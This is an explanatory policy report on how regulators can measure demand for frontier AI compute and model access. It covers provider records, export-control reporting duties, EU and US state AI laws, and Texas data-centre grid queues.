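# Disclosing demand for frontier AI compute and model access to regulators

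## What is demand for frontier compute and model access, and who can see it?

Demand for frontier AI compute is the computing work that companies want done to train and run the most capable AI models. "Compute" refers both to that work and to the hardware capacity behind it. Demand for model access is how much use people and businesses want to make of the finished models, whether through an app, a programming interface or a cloud company's catalogue. The two tend to move together because every answer a model produces takes chip time, but different companies hold the records and use different units.

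Most of these records are in private order books and billing systems. Much of what outsiders know comes from listed companies' disclosures to investors, which can be sparse. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported that Microsoft had just published quarterly revenue for Azure, one of the world's largest clouds, for the first time.

### From the chip to the customer

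Suppose an insurer pays for an AI assistant that summarises claims. The assistant runs on a chip that has passed through several companies, each of which kept a different record.

NVIDIA, the dominant chip designer, can see demand through its orders and sales. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of this came from "hyperscale" buyers, which NVIDIA defines as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and $47.5 billion from other data-centre buyers.

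NVIDIA often sells its chips to intermediaries, such as distributors and server builders, rather than to the company that will run them. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing, NVIDIA could only estimate that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. A regulator who asked NVIDIA where its chips went would therefore get, in part, an estimate.

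NVIDIA also defines the buyer categories itself, and can redraw them. In May 2026 it put hyperscale revenue for its first fiscal quarter at $37.9 billion. By August, NVIDIA's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* gave $43.1 billion for the same quarter, with total data-centre revenue unchanged. The revision substantially changed how much of the growth in demand seemed to come from each group of buyers. On the May figures, hyperscale sales had grown 12% over the previous quarter and sales to everyone else 31%. On the August figures, the growth rates were 2% and 60%.

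The server builder mounts the chips in machines and knows what it shipped and to whom. The machines then go to a compute provider, a company that runs AI chips in data centres and rents them out or uses them itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers record, based on providers' privacy policies, public data and conversations with providers. They hold the customer's name and payment details, the hardware the customer asked for and the hours it ran, all of which they need for billing. They also log power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working, and some log how busy each chip is. They do not normally see the customer's code or data.

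In the insurer's case, the compute provider's customer is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The provider knows how many chips the developer rented but probably doesn't know about the insurer. The developer knows how it divided those chips between training new models and inference (running finished ones). It measures inference in tokens, pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes. It can also log the requests it rejected for lack of capacity.

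A reseller may stand between the developer and the customer. Microsoft's Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported 100,000 Foundry customers and said the number using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year had quadrupled. Depending on the contract, the developer of a resold model may see little more than the reseller's total. Finished products add another layer. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants by the seat and increasingly by the credit, and Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits grew by more than 75% in one quarter. The insurer at the end of the chain is billed in seats or credits. It knows what the work was for, unlike anyone upstream, but usually doesn't know how many chips the work used.

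Some demand never produces an invoice, because a company that trains models in its own data centres is its own compute provider. Heim and colleagues count such companies as providers so that they can't avoid a rule by relabelling their compute use as internal.

### Served, contracted and unmet demand

"Demand" can mean what customers received, what they have signed up to receive, or what they asked for but could not get. Microsoft's accounts mention all three.

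Served demand is the compute or model use that a company actually delivered. The nearest public figure is Azure's revenue, which rose 48% over the year to September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release. Revenue is a rough proxy because it depends on price as well as quantity and includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

Contracted future demand is what customers have committed to buy. The same release puts Microsoft's backlog of signed commercial contracts at $677 billion. In July the figure was $678 billion, of which Microsoft expected to recognise roughly 30%, or about $200 billion, within twelve months. The backlog barely changed while Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48%, so two reasonable measures of demand diverged in the same quarter. The backlog also includes software subscriptions, and a single customer can change it substantially. Over the year to June, it grew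 84% with OpenAI's contracts and 25% without them. Commitments further up the supply chain are even harder to interpret. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear deals for memory, Tom's Hardware reported. Those sums reflect NVIDIA's expectations about its customers, who may not have ordered anything yet.

Unmet demand consists of requests that a company refused, delayed, rationed or left on a waiting list. Microsoft gives no figure for it. In October 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts "I thought we were going to catch up" and then "We are not", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s computing capacity crunch persists despite heavy spending* (2025). Microsoft was then planning to expand its AI capacity by more than 80% within the year, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A year later,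 The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026) reported Hood still saying that demand exceeded supply. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the gap between demand and supply had widened or narrowed.

Usage cannot exceed capacity. Suppose a provider rents out chips by the accelerator-hour, meaning one AI chip allocated for one hour.

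| Month | Capacity | Requested | Delivered | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| February | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| March | 110,000 | 200,000 | 110,000 | 90,000 |

From January to March, requests rose by 122% and deliveries by 22%. A regulator who received only the "delivered" column would see only the smaller increase. That column grew by exactly 10% between February and March because the provider added 10% more hardware, and it would have grown by the same amount if requests had stayed at 120,000. While capacity is full, usage figures do not show whether demand is rising or falling.

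Something close to this happened at Microsoft in the quarter to June 2026. Hood said that extra capacity from efficiency gains and faster installation was "quickly monetized", so Azure's growth partly measured how fast Microsoft could get machines running. NVIDIA (2026) likewise said that supply constrained its forecast of roughly 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028.

Adding the unmet column would help, but requests can overstate demand. A developer that needs 50,000 accelerator-hours may ask two providers. If one supplies them, the other still records 50,000 hours of unmet demand, even though the developer has what it needed. Customers who expect rationing may also ask for more than they need. True demand therefore probably lies between the hours delivered and the hours requested, and that range can be very wide in a severe shortage.

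### The units

| Unit | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Single arithmetic operations, added up | How much work went into this model? |
| FLOP per second | Operations in each second | How big a job could this cluster do, and how fast? |
| Accelerator-hour | One AI chip allocated for one hour | How much capacity did this customer book? |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation | How powerful is this chip for the purposes of US export rules? |
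| Token | Pieces of text or other data that a model reads or writes | How much use are customers making of this model? |

Accelerator-hours are the natural starting point, because providers already bill in them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert them into total operations. The sum is:

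total FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × the chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it is the weak point in estimating FLOP from chip-hours. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since lapsed, would need around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days, assuming 34% utilisation. That is about 130 million accelerator-hours. But with the H100's advertised peak of roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same formula gives about 38,000 chips. Although the hours on a bill are reliable, FLOP estimates derived from them can be off by a third or more, depending on the assumptions.

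Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the total FLOP a customer uses and its FLOP per second. A developer could stay under a reporting threshold for total FLOP by training part of a model with one provider and then moving to another. Each provider could still see from the FLOP per second that the customer's cluster was fast enough to cross the threshold if the customer had stayed.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's capacity, regardless of how the chip is used. For the H100, it is about 990 trillion operations per second × 16 bits, or 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts chips on one scale whether their makers quote speeds for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. A regulator can add up TPP across a data centre to get its installed capacity, but the total is the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

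Token counts are the measure of demand furthest from the hardware. Microsoft says it has quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of 2026. If throughput means tokens per chip, token use could have quadrupled without any new machines. Token counts can therefore show a boom in model use that accelerator-hours would miss, but they provide almost no information about training.

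### Why regulators want the figures and companies guard them

Egan and Heim argue mainly that a jump in a customer's compute use can serve as an early warning. More training compute typically produces a more capable model, so the customer may be building something with abilities that no outsider has tested. This inference is loose, since the jump could also come from serving more users. They also point to a gap in export controls. US rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, a Chinese company could rent the same chips through the cloud without any formal oversight.

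Competition authorities are interested instead in who gets supplied when there is not enough to go round. The risk factors in NVIDIA's filings list requests for information from regulators in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea, which NVIDIA says cover its efforts to allocate supply as well as its sales. Electricity grid planners also have to know about large loads well before they arrive, and Microsoft alone added about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the quarter to June 2026.

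Companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. A reservation for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, with start and end dates, reveals the timing and rough size of a training run, and a rival could guess when the next model will appear. Bills broken down by customer reveal who the customers are. Tokens served per accelerator-hour show how efficiently a developer runs its models, and anyone who also knows the published price and the cost of an accelerator-hour can estimate its margin. A log of refusals would show competitors which customers are unhappy and worth approaching.

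Heim and colleagues also worry that governments themselves might misuse what they learn about foreign customers. They see the small number of frontier customers as an advantage because the rules would burden few firms. However, having so few customers also makes each one's demand harder to keep secret. If only three developers rent compute at that scale, publishing their total hides very little about each developer, especially from the other two.

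### Four roles for compute providers

Compute providers are in the middle of the chain and already hold usable records, so Heim and colleagues propose that they act as intermediaries between AI companies and the state, much as banks do in the policing of money laundering. The proposal gives providers four roles.

As *securers*, providers protect models and customer data from theft, using measures that range from locks and guards to network defences. The paper describes current practice as good enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed ones.

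As *record keepers*, they collect and retain high-level information on who used how much compute. This role bears most directly on demand, and the paper rates it highly feasible because providers already do most of it. A provider might keep most of these records until a regulator asks for them, and report proactively only in cases such as a very large training run. The inventory of records covers hardware that customers requested and used, but not requests that the provider turned down. A scheme built on existing records would therefore have the blind spot shown in the table above.

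As *verifiers*, providers check customers' identities and test whether their declarations match what the machines did. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell large-scale training from inference and estimate the compute involved (the methods are described later, under cloud reporting). A provider can't confirm which data or code a customer used without looking inside the workload.

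As *enforcers*, they limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules. They can easily close an account, but they cannot currently block a particular model without access to the customer's code or data.

Verification and enforcement both depend on the provider being independent of the customer, which is often not the case at the frontier. Google trains its models in its own data centres, while OpenAI has close financial ties to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon. Heim and colleagues say that such providers and customers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of the customers they check.

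## What must companies already report about compute?

By December 2026, companies had to give governments in the United States and the European Union several kinds of information about compute, but little of it measures demand. The US federal duties come from export controls and mostly concern chips that leave the country. The EU's AI Act and the US state laws are safety rules that use training compute as a rough guide to a model's capability.

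| Rule | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Demand it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on chip exports to China (January 2026) | Exporter seeking a licence | Units shipped to US customers, evidence that US orders will not slip, names of some remote users | With each application | Commerce Department | Past US sales of one product, and perhaps orders still waiting |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026), exemption for US companies in five countries | Exporter | Details of the products shipped | Monthly | Commerce Department | New hardware, but not its use |
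| US remote-access rule, exemption for recommender systems | Supplier of the chips | The customer, the compute provided, the checks made | When claiming the exemption | Commerce Department | Compute by named customer, for one kind of work |
| EU AI Act | Model developer | That a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP in training | Within two weeks | European Commission | One model's training |
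| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | Safety plans, risk summaries, incidents | Quarterly for risk summaries, 15 days for most incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety plans, incidents | 72 hours for incidents | The public and the state | None |

### The 2023 order and two unfinished rules

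The United States once planned more direct reporting requirements. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from frontier developers and from the owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to report if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 doing 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The order did not specify the bit length, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on which one its owner used.

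The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, drafted two regulations to carry out the order.

The January 2024 draft dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) explains that providers would have had to verify their customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if it could produce a large model useful for malicious hacking. The report would have included the compute involved and the expected start and end dates.

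BIS would therefore have received a forecast of each customer's demand, sometimes before the training run began. No federal rule now in force provides this. However, the draft covered only large training runs by foreign customers, so the reports would not have shown a sharp rise in American developers' use or in anyone's inference.

Welch and Fist thought the plan sound but doubted that providers could apply the draft as written, because it described the models it covered as having "at least tens of billions of parameters" and set no compute threshold. They pointed out that providers could learn a lot from billing data, since a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is unlikely to be hosting an ordinary website. But they expected providers to need closer checks to avoid false alarms. They also asked whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor,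 tracking the models it was developing.

Their last worry matters for any statistics built from such reports. A customer who can afford a frontier training run can also afford shell companies and forged identities. These would hide who the customer is and make one large customer look like several small ones, so demand would seem more dispersed to the regulator than it was.

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report quarterly on any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had to answer follow-up questions. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence. It expected no more than about 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

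This measure came closer than any other in this history to a regular data series on frontier demand, because its reports would have been periodic and forward-looking. It still had a large gap, because a company whose inference load doubled on the same machines would have filed nearly the same report, and the reports would have left out requests that providers turned down.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised either regulation. The customer checks in the cloud proposal were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so BIS could in principle revive them. The quarterly reports on training runs would be harder to revive because the instruction to require them came from the revoked order.

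### Chips for China and the orders of US customers

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a direct figure on American demand. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and a memory bandwidth limit, including NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The change followed a December 2025 announcement by Trump, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

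An exporter that wants case-by-case review must state how many units of the product it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also show that its total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those US shipments.

If the exporter has shipped 400,000 units to US customers, it may send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The US count runs from the first shipment to the date of the application, so it cannot fall. If American buyers abandoned the chip for a newer one, the count would stay at 400,000 and the export allowance at 200,000. BIS could work out recent US shipments by comparing two applications. If the exporter reported 400,000 units in March and 430,000 in September, it shipped 30,000 in between. But BIS receives a new figure only when an exporter applies for a licence.

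The preamble expresses the cap as a share of product shipped, while the regulation uses aggregate TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single chip model, since every unit has the same TPP. They would differ if one application covered chips with different TPPs.

Exporters must also certify, with "necessary supporting data", that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer. The certification covers all of their advanced chips, including newer ones that they can't sell to China. They must also certify that the sale will not divert factory capacity from chips for US users. An order book with promised and actual delivery dates would be the obvious supporting evidence, and BIS could use it to learn about unmet demand as well as sales.

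BIS may not get anything so useful, because the rule doesn't specify the form of the data and allows for "normal lead times" without giving a number. If customers across the industry wait a year for chips, an exporter could argue that a year is normal and that nobody is being delayed. The certification would therefore be least informative in a long shortage. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

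If the Chinese buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. The rule does not require the exporter to say how much compute each user will get.

BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 extra applications a year, but applications may already be declining. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. A company with no plans to export has no reason to file, so the US government's figure on domestic chip demand depends on whether there is still a Chinese market for one ageing product, the H200.

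Congress had considered requiring a similar promise by law. The GAIN AI Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have given US buyers of advanced chips priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The version the Senate passed in 2025 would have required exporters to certify that they had no backlog of US orders, which is a more direct test of unmet demand than the January rule's promise of no delay. Congress dropped the measure from that year's defence bill after NVIDIA led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, as Eastland recounts. A few weeks later, the January rule put part of the same idea into licensing policy, which BIS can change much more easily than Congress can change a law.

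In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the new defence package, which still had to pass. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, said they aim to keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to tag exported chips to show which country they reach. On that description, the government would learn more about where chips are, but little more about how many chips American customers are waiting for.

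### Compute that restricted companies rent abroad

Chinese companies used the rental gap that Egan and Heim described. After the United States restricted sales to China, the most advanced chips began flowing into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand in quantities out of proportion to those countries' economies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. This Chinese demand therefore appeared in US sales figures as Malaysian or Singaporean.

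BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.

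#### How much compute triggers the rule

The threshold is more than 12 million aggregate TPP, added up over all the chips involved. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. For a newer chip such as NVIDIA's B200, rated at roughly 36,000 TPP, the number falls to about 330.

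This threshold is far below the frontier. Running 760 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 in the 2023 order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order.

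A low threshold helps detect demand, but the rule measures capacity at each site, so a customer can avoid it by spreading its demand across sites. BIS adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as a single system, but it counts unconnected facilities separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, and stay under the threshold at every one. It might still need a licence under an older control, which BIS now maintains applies where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's total compute.

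It is also unclear whose compute to add up. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes the test as more than 12 million TPP provided to "a" restricted-country company. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that such companies receive. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre, each has about 4.7 million TPP and together they have 14.2 million, so the data centre exceeds the limit only if their compute is combined.

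According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble extends the rule to customers outside the restricted countries who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. Some demand for model access therefore falls under a rule about chips. If a developer in Singapore served Chinese and Singaporean businesses from the same machines, the operator of its data centre would have to decide how much of that capacity to count.

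#### What suppliers must find out

Most of the information the rule generates stays with companies. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects companies to keep records of these checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives chip sellers a strong reason to learn about their customers' customers, which they often can't do now, as the first section described. The government sees the records only if it asks or if someone applies for a licence.

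The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing restricted companies with compute above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved. The operator is responsible whether or not it imported the chips. WilmerHale adds that the rule has no exception for overseas data centres run by US companies.

Operators of data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Their applications may give BIS its best information yet on Chinese demand for rented compute. This information will be incomplete, because some operators will drop these customers instead and others may say nothing.

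BIS has also invited companies to report past violations. It claims that its 2023 controls always covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, including chips in a third country that the Chinese company mostly used by renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* argues that the 2023 text never expressly included rented compute and that BIS is applying the ban retroactively. Companies that do report would presumably have to tell BIS who rented the chips and for how long, but they have less reason to report if they think BIS is wrong about the law.

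#### The reports that BIS will receive

Two exemptions from the rule come with reporting duties.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling or diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must then report to BIS every month. Reports are due on the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten, and WilmerHale says they must contain detailed product information.

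If Microsoft or Google expanded a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would know within weeks that the chips had arrived. Over a year, the reports would show how quickly US companies were adding capacity in those five countries. They would not show who rented the chips or how heavily the chips were used. They also do not cover US companies' data centres in Europe, Japan or the United States.

The other exemption applies to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper or videos for a social media feed. A data centre may provide restricted companies with any amount of compute without a licence if it is exclusively for these systems. The supplier must give BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and an account of the checks it made. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify.

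The report names a customer and gives an amount of compute, which is close to what a regulator studying demand would want, but it covers work that BIS considers harmless. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s to train a language model generates no report. TPP also measures the capacity set aside for the customer, not how much the customer uses. The exemption may also be temporary. Katten points out that the preamble contradicts it by giving operators who serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, and advises clients to check that the exemption is available before relying on it.

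#### Where the rule stops

The rule controls exports and transfers abroad. When an American data centre buys chips from an American seller, the chips stay in the country, so the rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents compute in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. The current rules therefore subject Chinese customers to closer scrutiny in Malaysian data centres than in American ones.

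Even the part that regulates overseas rental is legally uncertain. WilmerHale recalls that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had itself backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed that power. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that the House had passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company that loses a licence fight over rented compute could argue that Congress never gave BIS the authority. (Constitutional objections to compulsory reports are a separate matter and come later.)

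The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It was never meant to measure the market, so it would be unfair to judge it on that basis. But some host countries may start collecting figures that BIS does not. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia applies that requirement to every operator, its government will know more than the US government about total data centre capacity in the country.

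### Training thresholds in Europe and the US states

Unlike most current laws, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to report based on how much compute they have used. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. By the formula in the first section, 10^25 FLOP is about 8 million H100-hours at 34% utilisation.

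Because the duty can arise before training ends, the Commission may learn of a large run while it is still under way. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines encourage developers to estimate total training compute before they start. Developers can base the estimate on the hardware (number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation) or on the model's structure and the amount of training data. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, which is reasonable for deciding whether a model is above a threshold but could hide a substantial change in demand from one model to the next.

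Developers of general-purpose AI models must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this to the Commission's AI Office on request, so the Commission can find out how much compute was used to train each covered model.

What it can't get from these provisions is a running figure for demand. A notification covers a single model. It doesn't include the compute that the developer spends on serving customers, or on experiments that contribute to no finished model. Imagine two developers that each use 8 million H100-hours to train a model. One model flops, and the other becomes so popular that answering its users takes another 8 million H100-hours every month. Both developers have filed the same notification, although by the end of the year the second may have used more than ten times as much compute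 as the first. (The Commission can also classify a model as systemic on other grounds, including its number of business users, which matters more for model access.)

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All of them must report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

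The law uses compute to decide which developers have duties, but it doesn't require them to report how much they used. A company that trains one model just above 10^26 operations and a company that trains five models at ten times that level both count as frontier developers. The state could infer that each had crossed the threshold, but it would learn nothing about their cloud contracts or how much inference they run. It would also miss large users of compute that train no frontier models, such as a bank or drug company that rents thousands of chips to run another company's model.

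New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Large developers must also register with the state, which will give New York a list of companies it might ask about compute, but no compute figures. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI safety. The California and New York laws, like the EU's notification requirement, apply to developers. They don't require compute providers to report what they rent out, although providers have the billing records to report on many customers at once.

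## What do power requests, company accounts and prices reveal about demand?

Regulators can learn something about demand without new reports from AI companies. Data centre operators have to request electricity, listed companies have to publish accounts, and rented chips have a market price. But nobody set up these records to measure demand for AI, and they can mislead badly.

### Requests to join the grid

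A large data centre needs a grid connection unless it generates its own power, so developers often apply years in advance. The largest known set of requests is in Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. ERCOT's chief executive told state senators in July that it was tracking about 474 gigawatts (GW) of large requests, roughly 90% of it for data centres (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The most power the grid has ever delivered at once is 91 GW, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

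The queue also grew from under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the eleven months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update* (2026). But requests can arrive in large batches. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reported 137 new submissions, totalling about 140 GW, that staff had not yet added to the queue. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed the spring jump to a large number of requests from a single utility, Oncor. A regulator watching for a surge in demand would have seen one here, but its timing depended partly on when Oncor submitted its requests.

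Most of the requests are at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives this breakdown for April 2026:

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No engineering studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

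Even the last row overstates the sites' power use, because ERCOT adds up the most power each site has ever drawn. By ERCOT's count, the sites' peaks in a single month added up to only 3.9 GW, or 43% of the 9 GW it had approved them to use.

### Why one project files several requests

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre and doesn't know which utility can connect it first. It can request power from three utilities, build wherever it gets the earliest connection date and withdraw the other two requests. Until it withdraws them, the utilities' queues show a total of 1,500 megawatts of demand for a 500-megawatt project.

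The Texas Legislature tried to deal with this in *S.B. No. 6* (2025). The law requires customers asking for a connection at a site of 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility if they are pursuing a "substantially similar request" elsewhere in the state. This duty applies only if approval of the other request would lead the customer to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer may withhold or anonymise competitively sensitive details, and the utility may share the disclosure only with ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission.

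That definition separates duplicates from phases of the same project. Galaxy (2026), a data-centre developer, lists four separate loads at its Helios campus in Texas, of 800, 830, 1,000 and 1,000 megawatts. If Galaxy plans to build all four, they are not duplicates, and a regulator who counted only one request per campus would understate its plans by more than 2,600 megawatts.

The final law requires developers to disclose similar requests only within Texas, although an earlier draft from the Texas Legislature (2025) covered those "inside or outside this state". A developer choosing between Texas and Ohio can therefore appear in both states' queues without this law requiring it to tell either utility.

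The other gap is probably harder to close. Under the law, each customer discloses only its own requests, but several developers may be competing for the same tenant. If an AI company wants 500 megawatts and three developers each request that much in the hope of hosting it, none of them has a duplicate to disclose. Only the AI company knows that the three requests represent one need. The same double counting occurs when an AI company asks two cloud companies for the same accelerator-hours.

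Texas also makes speculative requests expensive. Senate Bill 6 requires a study fee of at least $100,000, proof of control over the site and a financial commitment. For ERCOT's first group study, customers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt project. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained, so it would lose at least $20 million of a $25 million deposit. That should deter many duplicate requests, but the loss is small compared with the cost of a 500-megawatt data centre, and the state may soften the rule.

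### Sorting real projects from speculative ones

ERCOT considered discounting its queue by a "realization rate", based on how often past projects had switched on when expected. If one requested gigawatt in ten had been built, the 474 GW queue would shrink to about 47 GW. This method assumes that today's requests resemble earlier ones, which would not hold if speculative filings had surged. ERCOT recommended relying instead on projects that qualified for its first group study, Batch Zero.

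In its Batch Zero study, ERCOT assesses competing projects of 75 megawatts or more together to determine how much power the grid can give each. In September it provisionally put 66.4 GW in its firmest tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier whose share of grid capacity will depend on the study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT excluded 302.2 GW. The firmest tier is about a seventh of the headline figure but eleven times the load that was running in April.

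These tiers measure how prepared a project is, which is only loosely related to demand for computing. A well-funded AI company that started late could land in the excluded group, while a developer with no tenant could qualify by paying for studies and security. The tiers are also not final, because ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) makes inclusion conditional on later checks and lets developers dispute the results.

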